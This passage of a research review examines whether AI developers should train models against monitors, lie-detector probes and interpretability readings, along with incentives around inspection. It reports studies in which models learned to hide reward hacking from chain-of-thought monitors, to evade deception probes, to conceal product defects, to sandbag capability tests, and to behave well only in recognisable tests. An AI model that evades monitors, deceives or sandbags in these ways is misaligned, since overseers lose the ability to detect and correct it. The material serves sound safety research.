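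With a little training against the monitor, the agent became more capable and hacked no more than before. With more, it kept hacking but learned to fool the monitor with reasoning that looked harmless. In a simpler task designed to invite cheating, the penalized agent cheated less than an unpenalized one but still fairly often, and the monitor no longer flagged its cheating. Without a separate measure of cheating, the researchers would have thought this agent was honest. They recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. They also tried using the monitor only to discard flagged answers, with mixed results.

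Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a lie detector that reads a model's activations. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's instructions record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained the detector, a probe, on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The labels imitated human raters who prefer a pleasant lie to the truth unless the probe warns them. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on these labels.

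If the probe catches a share *d* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns 2 − 3*d* on average. This is more than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth only if *d* is below one third. If the probe catches 70% of lies, it would earn −0.1. At that catch rate, lying can therefore earn more than telling the truth only if the model tells the particular lies that the probe misses, which it has to discover by trial and error.

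The results fit this reasoning. Some models generated their own answers during training and learned from the scores, which allows a lot of trial and error. These models lied in more than 85% of cases when the probe's catch rate was below roughly 70–75%. One model trained with a 95% catch rate lied in 8% of cases, and another trained with a 57% catch rate lied in 93%. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied in less than 25% of cases at realistic catch rates.

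A third factor was the penalty for drifting from a more honest starting model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, training methods that explore little, a strong penalty for drift, and a separate monitor that is never used in training.

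These conditions are hard to meet. The best-known deception probe has a corrected catch rate of 73.2%, close to the point where the models started lying, although that point probably varies between datasets. Developers of reasoning models tend to use increasingly weak drift penalties, and the method that led to the most lying usually produces better models in other respects. Cundy and Gleave used only one dataset, and a simple formula in place of human raters. They expect larger models to be easier for probes to read, but also to learn evasion from fewer examples.

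Evasion in this experiment was only partial. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% probe scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms. An overseer who learns that a developer has trained on a detector can therefore still get some information from the raw scores, which is a reason to request them as well as the pass or fail result.

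### The proposed ban and its exceptions

thezvi calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" and wants developers never to use it. On this view, a developer should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on what a tool reveals about that. Misbehaviour that escapes the tool would otherwise survive training, and the developer would lose the means of finding it.

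A formula in *When should we train against a scheming monitor* supports a near-total ban even under kinder assumptions. It concerns models that scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. Suppose training removes every schemer that the monitor can detect and does nothing else. The chance of ending up with an undetectable schemer is then:

*P*(undetectable) ÷ (*P*(aligned) + *P*(undetectable))

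If 10% of models would otherwise be aligned, 81% would be detectable schemers and 9% would be undetectable schemers, training on inspection results raises the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 53% and the chance of an undetectable schemer from 9% to 47%. The second increase is about five times the risk for a developer that would have shelved any model the monitor flagged. A developer that would have kept retraining until a model passed already faced the same 47% risk. The case for the ban is therefore strongest when the developer is willing to shelve flagged models. It is weaker if training against detectable schemers also makes undetectable ones less common, and the post includes a separate coefficient for this effect.

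The ban is hard to apply consistently because readings can influence training indirectly. Suppose a set of training tasks contains 100 flaws that a model could exploit, and a monitor reveals 80 of them. Fixing those 80 is ordinary good practice, but any cheating the model learns afterwards will exploit the 20 that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but said they had found no evidence of it so far. A ban that covered such repairs would force developers to leave known flaws in place. A workable rule should say whether staff may use readings to repair tasks, filter training data or choose between versions of a model, because "we do not train on readings" does not make this clear.

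Readings can become less informative even if they are kept out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start producing safe-looking reasoning too. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. A developer could therefore fully keep a promise to exclude readings from training and still find them less informative than before. The researchers propose two remedies.

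Other researchers would allow some training on inspection results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for more openness to using imperfect measures of good behaviour in training, while accepting that training on them partly selects for hidden misbehaviour.

One way to use inspection results in training depends on keeping a system's beliefs separate from its desires. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even far away, so something like a reading of their beliefs affects what they find rewarding. But wanting to feel better does not directly change the belief. In a similar AI, a reading of its beliefs could influence its desires without giving training a direct way to corrupt the reading. Today's language models lack this separation because training adjusts the same weights for both. Even with the separation, a system that happened to deceive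 in a way the inspection missed would be rewarded for it and repeat it.

Another exception would permit training against a fixed detector but not against one that the developer keeps refitting to the model. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, researchers may be able to train a new probe that works, but if they refit the probe every hundred steps, training pushes the model towards internal activity that no probe of that kind can read. A stricter proposal allows training on readings only after all other training has ended, and requires the developer to run its safety evaluations on a copy saved before that training begins.

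Whether training leads to evasion may also depend on whether evasion is easier to learn than the desired behaviour. If so, readings may be safer to use against ordinary faults, such as factual errors, than against deception. But habits a model learns while avoiding one detector could also help it avoid others.

### Rewarding factual accuracy with internal features

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried such training on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized Google model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. One probe located factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimated from the model's activations whether each claim was false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores formed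 part of the reward. A larger model with web search had labelled the examples used to train the probes.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 of those 58 percentage points. The corrections themselves accounted for 13, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and no training on the probes, so more than half of the benefit did not require the disputed training.

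Prasad and colleagues checked whether the trained model had learned to evade the probes used to score it. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The probes also worked equally well on its activations and the original model's. During training, the researchers had run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that changes in the trained model's internal activity could not affect the score. They conclude that learning to be accurate was easier than learning to evade the probes, but accept that further training might reverse this.

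Freezing the model that the probe reads does not fully prevent evasion. Cundy and Gleave also ran their detector on the original model's activations, and their trained models still learned to evade it. But their raters preferred undetected lies to the truth, while nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured false claims. The Goodfire result is therefore weak evidence about deception, where a model may gain something by continuing to deceive. The evidence of Goodfire's success is also not fully independent, because the large model that labelled the probes' examples also judged the final answers, though the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

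Training on probe readings could appeal to developers because it saves money. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and about $344,000 with the larger model using web search. A developer that promises not to train on readings would give up savings of this kind.

### Training for monitorability

A developer might also train a model to be easier to read without telling it what any monitor found. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this for the chain of thought. They reward reasoning that carries information about the answer that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer. The reward for a pair is based on:

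log *P*(answer, given its own reasoning) − log (average *P*(answer) over all the reasoning sampled for that prompt)

If an answer has an 80% probability after its own reasoning but only 20% on average, the reasoning is highly informative about the answer and earns a high reward. If both probabilities are 20%, the reward is zero. The researchers divide the result by the length of the answer and concentrate training on the least informative reasoning. They also limit how much the model's answers after a given piece of reasoning can differ from the original model's, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code.

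They tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor for different reasons. For the first test, they trained a model to reason briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as scored by another language model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

In the second test, they used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating. The figures for the limited version of the method are averages over five training runs, and those for the version without the limit are averages over three:

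| | Cheating | Correct solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, with the limit on changes to answers | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the limit in place, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

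In the third test, Anwar and colleagues followed other researchers' design and trained a customer-support model on texts that taught it to conceal product defects. Further texts said that a monitor read the model's reasoning and that the model would face shutdown if the monitor found it planning to conceal something. The texts contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the model received no reward or penalty for how it reasoned. It kept denying defects, but its reasoning revealed less of its strategy. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6% of conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials.

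After training for monitorability, the model denied defects in 24.5% of those conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from roughly 34% of conversations to about 2%. Merely describing a monitor and its consequences can therefore make a model's reasoning less informative, even if nobody trains against the monitor, though in this case the damage was largely reversible. But the researchers had first taught the model to conceal defects, so a model without that habit might react differently.

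Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models that had not been deliberately given a problem. Both text monitors and activation probes got better at predicting whether an answer would be safe. The probes' balanced accuracy rose from 71% to 80% on one set of harmful requests and by three to five percentage points on two others. Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning, but when they checked on science questions, they found no meaningful increase in the models' ability to control their reasoning. It remains unknown whether the benefits would last through further training or extend to stronger models that had started hiding things on their own.

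The method would break a ban on training anything but the output, because it rewards the reasoning itself, but it would be compatible with a promise to keep detectors' verdicts out of training. That promise may be the better one to put in a rule, since it protects the detector's independence while leaving developers free to make models more readable.

### Why the promise is hard to keep

Developers are most tempted to train on inspection results when other signals miss most of a model's misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times during training. If its outputs reveal 95 of these cases, a detector that catches 70% of the rest gives the developer only 3 or 4 more to correct. If the outputs reveal only 20, the same detector adds 56. A developer that promises not to train on the detector's results therefore gives up the most when its model hides misbehavior well, which is also when the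 overseer depends most on a detector that training has not affected.

Limited budgets add to the temptation to train against the test. In the example with the 90% test, only 18% of models pass, so a developer that can afford three training runs has a 55% chance that none of its models will. It can then shelve the last model or train it against the test until it passes. Before the first run, the developer would want to save the test for an honest final check, but after the third failure it has already made that check and can only use the test as a training signal.

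The developer can also persuade itself that the training worked. In the earlier release example, it would release the model if it thought the chance of deception was below 37.5%. To justify release after training against the detector, it only has to believe that the training usually removed the deception and rarely hid it. The developer can no longer use the detector to check this, because the readings would be clean either way.

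A developer can also break the promise by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents. Even when the steps are deliberate, the people taking them may not recognize that they are breaking the promise. Staff might repair a flagged task, drop some flagged conversations from the training data and then choose the version of the model with the fewest flags. They may have a good reason for each step, but together the steps may amount to training on the inspection results.

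## Making the rule credible to the model

During training, a developer can change a model's behaviour with rewards and penalties whether or not the model expects them, because training strengthens whatever earned a reward. But a developer carries out a threat to shelve or retrain a finished model only after the behaviour the threat was supposed to prevent, so the threat can only influence a model that predicts the consequence and prefers to avoid it. The customer-support model described earlier reasoned less openly after reading about a monitor, so a threat that a model believes may also make the model harder to inspect.

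### What the model can check

Although an overseer can inspect a model, the model knows the developer's rules only through training data and prompts that the developer chose or could have altered. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains why this makes offers to a model hard to believe. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and no law stops anyone from defrauding an AI. The model often cannot tell whether a message comes from its developer or from a customer posing as the developer.

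Suppose a developer promises leniency to any model that admits to a hidden goal. If the developer has staged 99 such offers in experiments for every genuine one, and they all look alike, the model has good reason to think any given offer has a 1% chance of being genuine. Each additional staged offer makes the genuine ones less credible.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that developers reserve a pair of text markers, called honesty tags, for statements they guarantee to be true. The developer would train its models to recognise the tags and would filter them out of users' messages. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. For experiments that require models with no knowledge of the policy, the developer would promise not to make those models false offers of cooperation. The draft policy would let the developer put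 false statements inside the tags when testing models that must withstand any possible input, but only after training those models not to trust the tags.

A model still could not audit the log. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion about the policy would be hard to fake, and that an advanced model could tell real discussion from invented text. It presents the draft as a rough note. The policy would have a drawback, because staged offers can teach researchers a lot about how models behave. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* also accepts that there are good reasons to show AIs false inputs. It adds that people's moral intuitions about honesty would give developers a further reason to keep their promises.

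The model's uncertainty also helps the overseer, because a model that cannot tell a genuine offer from a staged one may also be unable to tell a real opportunity to misbehave from a staged one.

### Tests that look like the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an overseer who cannot read an AI's aims, limit its actions or punish it. The overseer can only test the AI and then decide whether to deploy it. In each test and in deployment, the AI either behaves well or misbehaves. An aligned AI always wants to behave well. A misaligned AI gains *R* if it misbehaves in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if it is not deployed. Its actions in tests matter to it only because they affect whether it is deployed. If it can recognize the tests, it behaves well in all of them and misbehaves in deployment, so the overseer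 learns nothing from the tests.

The overseer can prevent this by making the tests look like the real task and erasing the AI's memory after each one, for example by running fresh copies of the same saved model. Economists call this imperfect recall. The AI knows how the whole procedure works but not which stage it has reached, so it has to behave well with the same probability, *p*, at every stage. Suppose the overseer deploys only AIs that behave well in all *N* tests. A misaligned AI's expected payoff is then:

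*p*^*N* × [(1 − *p*) × *R* − *p*]

The AI does best by choosing:

*p* = *N* / (*N* + 1) × *R* / (*R* + 1)

In the simplest case there is one test and *R* is 1, so *p* is 25%. If the AI never behaved well, the overseer would never deploy it, and if it always did, the overseer would deploy it to do something it dislikes. Behaving well a quarter of the time means that it fails the test in 75% of cases, passes and then misbehaves in about 19%, and passes and then behaves well in about 6%. Chen and colleagues call it screening when the test catches a misaligned AI before deployment, and discipline when a misaligned AI passes and still behaves well.

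With more tests, the AI behaves well more often, but it also has to do so more times in a row:

| Tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Misaligned AIs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

The overseer doesn't need to bind itself to this policy if it has enough tests. Suppose that half of all AIs are misaligned, and that the overseer gains 1 from good behaviour in deployment and loses 1 from misbehaviour. An AI that passes one test has an 80% chance of being aligned, and deploying it gains 0.7 on average. An AI that fails must be misaligned, and deploying it would lose 0.5 on average. The overseer therefore wants to do what the policy requires. If 90% of AIs were misaligned, deploying after one pass would lose about 0.04, so the overseer would refuse. But deploying after two passes would gain about 0.33.

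Commitment matters when even a misaligned AI can be useful. Suppose good behaviour is worth 3 to the overseer, misbehaviour is still worth −1, and *R* is 3. The AI would accept deployment even if it had to behave well up to 75% of the time. An overseer that could commit might run a very long series of tests and deploy only AIs that behaved well in at least 70% of them. A misaligned AI would then behave well slightly more than 70% of the time, and deploying it would be worth about 1.8. Without commitment, the overseer can credibly threaten to reject only an AI that would do harm on balance. It would waive the 70% threshold for an AI that behaved well half the time, because deploying that AI would still be worth 1. A misaligned AI would foresee this and behave worse. Chen and colleagues show that in this case it behaves well only 25% of the time, and the overseer gains nothing by deploying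 it.

Another way to keep the AI uncertain is to let it remember everything but choose the number of tests at random. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99 and *R* is 1, a misaligned AI does best by misbehaving at the first opportunity, and the overseer catches it 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, however, the overseer has to deploy an AI it has never tested, and an overseer with serious doubts would rather test it first. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment these random tests are useless. A misaligned AI misbehaves at the last point where the overseer might deploy it, because it knows this task is real. A doubtful overseer therefore won't deploy it there, which makes the point before that the last one, and the same reasoning applies again. Erasing the AI's memory partly substitutes for the overseer's commitment.

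The AI may notice clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests still screen out misaligned AIs if every clue the AI could see in deployment also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. Suppose the real task always looks realistic, but only one test in ten does. The AI can behave well in the obvious tests and take risks only when a task looks realistic. With *R* at 1 and 50 tests, about 3% of misaligned AIs would pass, compared with 1.3% for five tests that all looked realistic. But if some feature of deployment, such as access to a bank's live payment system, never appears in testing, the AI can behave well until it sees that feature.

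Bergemann and colleagues cite a study in which frontier models distinguished test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance. An overseer with white-box access might be able to look for internal signs that a model took a task for a test, and disregard the result if it finds them. That would make inspection useful even if no probe could identify the model's aims.

The proof also assumes that the overseer can judge the AI's behaviour in tests perfectly, which is easier when the AI is asked for a mathematical proof than for a year-long business plan. It leaves out retraining, too. Chen and colleagues note that the threat of rejection might have less effect on a misaligned AI that expected a failed test to lead to the deployment of another AI with similar aims. However, their main case is demanding, because the misaligned AI would rather stay undeployed than behave well. If it preferred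 deployment on the overseer's terms to staying undeployed, the threat of rejection could make it behave well every time, even without commitment or memory erasure.

### When a model gains by hiding what it can do

Developers' safety policies often impose stricter limits on more capable models, which gives a model a reason to underperform in capability tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions or to training that removed the ability.

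Their own model of sandbagging extends the earlier example of an AI whose bias makes it want to spend too large a share of a budget. The AI now also has a capability, *c*, the largest share it can spend. A test measures capability before the human sets the cap. The AI can score below its true capability but not above it, just as a fluent speaker can fake a poor accent more easily than a beginner can fake a good one.

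If the human knows the bias, the best cap is 1 minus the bias, or the AI's capability if that is lower. Whether the AI has a reason to sandbag depends on how bias changes with capability:

| How bias changes | Capability | Bias | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: 0.5 − 0.4*c* | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rises: 0.4*c* − 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When bias falls with capability, a stronger model that posed as the weaker one would lower its cap from 0.9 to 0.75, so it does better by being honest. The weaker model cannot fake the higher score, and the higher cap would make no difference to it, because it can use at most 0.75. When bias rises with capability, the stronger model can raise its cap from 0.7 to 0.75 by posing as the weaker one.

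Bergemann and colleagues prove that a set of caps gives models no reason to sandbag only if the cap never falls as the score rises. If bias falls with capability, the human does as well as if they knew each model's capability and bias. If bias rises with capability, the human's best option is to set one cap for all models, so the test is useless for setting limits. If bias first rises and then falls, the human must treat some intermediate models alike but can give the most capable ones more freedom.

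In the table's second case, sandbagging does little damage. It raises the human's loss from the stronger model by only about 1%, from 0.0540 to 0.0547. The damage is greater when the models differ more. Suppose a weaker model has capability 0.9 and no bias, a stronger one has capability 1 and a bias of 0.5, and both are equally likely. The formulas then give these results:

| Policy | Cap for the weaker model | Cap for the stronger model | Average loss |
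|---|---|---|---|
| Caps based on test scores, with sandbagging | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| One cap for both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| Caps based on an accurate reading of bias | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

A reading that was correct 80% of the time would lower the loss from 0.054 to about 0.050, roughly a third of the reduction a perfect reading would give. Reading the model's capability would work as well as reading its bias here, because the human knows how the two are related. If the human were unsure of that relation, reading bias would be more useful.

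If more capable models were less biased, the model would already have a reason to give an honest test score, and neither reading would improve on it. The value of inspection therefore depends partly on whether more capable models tend to be better or worse aligned, which cannot be determined from the theory.

A developer without such a reading could promise to apply the same cap whatever the score. The stronger model would then lose nothing by showing its full ability, and the developer would at least learn which model it had. But the promise would be hard to keep, because once a model scored 1, the developer would know that the model's bias was 0.5 and would want to lower the cap from 0.65 to 0.5.

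### Immunity for confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to encourage honesty by having a model complete a task and then write a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could change the reward for the original answer.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 10 by cheating on a coding task, and an honest confession earns 1. If the confession does not affect the main reward, a model that cheats gets 11 if it admits it and 10 if it denies it. If the developer cancelled the main reward after a confession, admitting the cheating would earn only 1, and training would favour denial.

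The model does not have to believe any promise for this to work, because training applies the rewards directly. The developer still has to resist lowering an answer's reward when a confession reveals that the answer deserved less, because doing so would teach the model not to confess. In evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average.

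The immunity covers only the main reward. If the developer uses confessions to decide which models to shelve, a model that cares about its future still has a reason to stay silent. The method also cannot reveal faults that the model doesn't recognize, and the developer needs some way to judge whether a confession is true. The method is therefore better evidence about whether models will admit ordinary shortcuts than about whether they will admit a hidden goal.

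### Deals with models that have hidden goals

Other researchers would offer a misaligned AI something it wants. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that pursue hidden goals but have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. An AI cannot sign a contract, so trustees would act for it, and the AI would mainly have to trust them instead of the developer. Most of the money would stay invested until people could use better interpretability tools and stored records to check whether the AI had kept the deal.

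If an AI would lose 1 unit of value by revealing a hidden goal and values the promised payment at 3 units, it expects to gain by accepting the offer only if it thinks the chance of being paid is above one third. If it valued the payment at 10 units, a chance above 10% would be enough. But Redwood Research warns that an offer that is too generous may be harder to believe.

Better inspection would help to settle such a deal but could discourage an AI from discussing it. An AI that shows interest reveals that it may have something to hide, and the developer could use that information and offer nothing in return. By default, the AI also forgets the conversation, while the developer keeps the transcript. Redwood Research suggests that developers promise to compensate an AI for what it reveals in negotiations. It also thinks that technical guarantees that the AI can think privately during the talks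 would make human promises more credible. A developer could keep its probes running if it can commit not to exploit the readings, but otherwise it might learn more by switching them off until the deal is complete.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which humans pay only after checking that the AI complied and that it would spend the money acceptably. The second condition is sensible, but it gives the humans another reason not to pay, so a cautious AI would value the offer even less.

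*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete soon. For example, a developer could ask a retired model to point out where copies of it had secretly sabotaged safety research. Staff could check the evidence and then reward the model, if it wanted something they could provide immediately. Such deals also avoid promising resources that belong to future generations, which a company has no authority to promise. The post describes human credibility as a more tractable problem than earlier writers did. It argues that they gave too little attention to the AI's credibility, because an AI cannot credibly promise things that nobody can check in the near term.

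*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this objection much further. It considers a young AI that promises to share the future with humanity if people let it become superintelligent. According to the essay, people often keep promises because evolution gave them an instinctive dislike of cheating, and training is unlikely to produce the same instinct in an AI. Once the AI was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. The mature AI might also feel no more bound by the promise than an adult does by one made at age four.

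Even if an AI could bind itself, humans could not tell its promise from a false one. The essay compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. A buyer who can't inspect cars also attracts sellers with broken ones. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises only to those who can tell whether it will keep them.

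The objection is strongest against deals in which humans give up control first and the AI is supposed to reciprocate later. In Redwood Research's version, the AI usually helps first and humans pay later, so when humans can check the help, the AI has more reason than they do to worry about being cheated. But the deals may also include a promise not to attempt a takeover, and the objection applies much more strongly to that promise. Redwood Research replies that delayed payment gives the AI a stake in a future that humans control. This gives the AI a reason to keep its promise only as long as it expects to gain more from the payment than from a takeover.

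### When both sides can read each other

The deal to pay an AI for revealing a hidden goal can be written as a game. The AI loses 1 by revealing the goal and gains 3 from the payment. Suppose the developer gains 5 from the information and loses 2 by paying. If both keep the deal, the AI comes out 2 ahead and the developer 3 ahead. If neither does anything, both get 0. But whatever the other side does, the developer is 2 better off not paying and the AI is 1 better off saying nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides have reason to break the deal even though both would be better off if they kept it.

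Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows how two programs could escape this trap. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit the same program, which has instructions for either role. It keeps the deal if the other program is identical and breaks it otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would detect the difference and break the deal. The players can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once, without courts or reputations.

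An exact match is fragile because one extra comma would end the cooperation. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* describes a less fragile version called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proved that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

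These results concern what the players will do, but a player may also have private information, such as its capability or bias. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022) studies players who can commit to reveal such information only if the other player has committed to respond in a suitable way. They prove that, under certain conditions, these players can reach outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse.

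In the sandbagging example, the developer's average loss was 0.054 with one cap of 0.65 for both models. Suppose each model could read the developer's rule and verifiably reveal its bias on condition that the rule never gave it a cap below 0.65. The developer could then raise the weaker model's cap to 0.9 and leave the stronger one's at 0.65. This would reduce the developer's average loss to 0.047 without making either model worse off.

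Under one-way inspection, the developer reads the bias without having made any promise and sets the stronger model's cap at 0.5. The developer's average loss falls further, to 0.042, but the stronger model has less freedom than it would with no inspection. The model therefore has a reason to make its bias harder to read, which it would not have under the conditional arrangement. The developer gains more from one-way inspection only if its readings stay accurate despite that incentive.

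In a deal, moreover, only the developer can inspect the other party. Earlier work on simulation found that it helps in trust games when the player who moves first can check what the other will do. Here the AI moves first by revealing its goal, and it needs to know whether the developer will pay. However closely the developer reads the AI, the developer will still be 2 better off keeping the money, and an AI that expects this will reveal nothing.

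If the developer could bind itself to pay the AI whenever a reading showed that the AI had been honest, and the AI believed this, the AI would not need to inspect the developer in return. But current readings are far less reliable than the proofs FairBot depends on, and the AI could not read the developer as it would a program, because the developer is a company whose staff and plans change.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could act as commitment devices by carrying out promises with complex conditions. A developer could give such an agent control of the payment and show the agent's code to the model. The developer could no longer change its mind when the payment fell due, but it would also lose the chance to correct a mistake. The model could check the rule but would still have to trust the developer's claim that the code it had read was the code that controlled the payment.

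## Keeping developers willing to inspect their own models

If a rule requires a developer to shelve any model that the tool flags, the developer has a reason not to inspect its models. An inspection could block a launch, while skipping it does the developer no harm until something goes wrong. A strict rule may therefore leave an overseer that relies on the developer's own inspections with no information, the opposite of the earlier example, in which the regulator became too forgiving because it saw too much.

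Suppose that inspecting a model costs 1, that shelving a flagged model costs 100, and that the tool flags exactly the 5% of models that have a fault. A developer that inspects its models spends an average of 6 on each, 1 for the inspection and 5 for shelving. A developer that doesn't inspect releases the faulty models along with the rest. Inspecting therefore benefits the developer only if the liability it expects from an undetected fault exceeds 120, since 5% of 120 is 6. If the overseer cut the cost of shelving to 60, for example by letting the developer repair the model and resubmit it once, inspecting would cost an average of 4 and the threshold would fall to 80.

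Inspection often has other uses, and a strict rule can discourage those too. Suppose inspection also helps staff fix ordinary bugs, which is worth 3 to the developer. Without the rule, the developer would inspect every model, because this benefit exceeds the inspection cost of 1, and its staff would at least know about the faults. With the rule, inspection costs 6 and brings in 3, so a developer that expects a liability below 60 stops inspecting.

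False alarms make developers even less willing to inspect their models. Suppose again that 1% of models are deceptive, and that a developer uses the earlier tool, which catches 90% of deceptive models and raises false alarms on 5% of honest ones. The developer would have to shelve almost 6% of its models to stop the 0.9% that would do harm, so it would inspect them only if it expected a liability of at least about 760. If the tool raised false alarms on only 0.5% of honest models, the threshold would be about 270. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so in the first example a start-up worth 100 would never inspect its models, however much damage a fault might do.

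### Liability for a fault nobody looked for

Whether developers inspect their models therefore depends partly on what the law makes them pay for faults they didn't know about. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) compares two kinds of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle 2014) summarizes Shavell's results. Strict liability leads firms to gather the socially best amount of information, because they bear the whole cost of staying ignorant. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the rule's details, particularly whether courts consider the decision to become informed or only the level of care.

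An AI developer's willingness to inspect its own model could depend on how courts define carelessness. If a court asks only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it knew, a developer that never inspected its model has a defence that one with a worrying probe reading lacks. That defence fails if the court also counts the failure to inspect as carelessness.

A negligence rule can also lead firms to inspect too much. In another 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that it gives people too much reason to seek information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. Suppose an inspection costs 3 and reduces expected harm from 10 to 8. The inspection costs more than the harm it prevents, but a developer that would otherwise be liable for the full 10 will pay for it if doing so satisfies the court.

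The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is closer to strict liability. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021, since revised) notes that the directive extends no-fault liability to software and AI systems, although liability for AI errors still rests mainly on national law. Member states have until December 2026 to apply the directive. Under no-fault liability, a developer gains no defence by leaving a model unexamined. But the developer still compares the cost of inspection with the payments it expects to make, which may be small if victims can't trace the harm to the model.

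### What outsiders can infer from silence

A developer's customers might supply the missing pressure by treating silence as bad news. Suppose every developer has inspected its model and knows the expected harm, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If customers assume 50 for a developer that publishes nothing, every developer with a reading below 50 gains by publishing it. Customers then realize that the silent developers are all above 50 and assume 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst reading has any reason to stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If the argument held for AI, overseers would not need to require disclosure.

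The argument fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a developer looked. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When a firm says nothing, consumers suspect the worst only up to a point, because the firm may simply not know. If only some of the developers in the example have looked, and customers know the share but not which ones, the calculation gives these results:

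| Share of developers that looked | Harm that customers infer from silence | Share of those with a reading who hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 99% | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | Almost none |

Even when nine developers in ten have looked, about a quarter of them can hide what they found among those who never looked.

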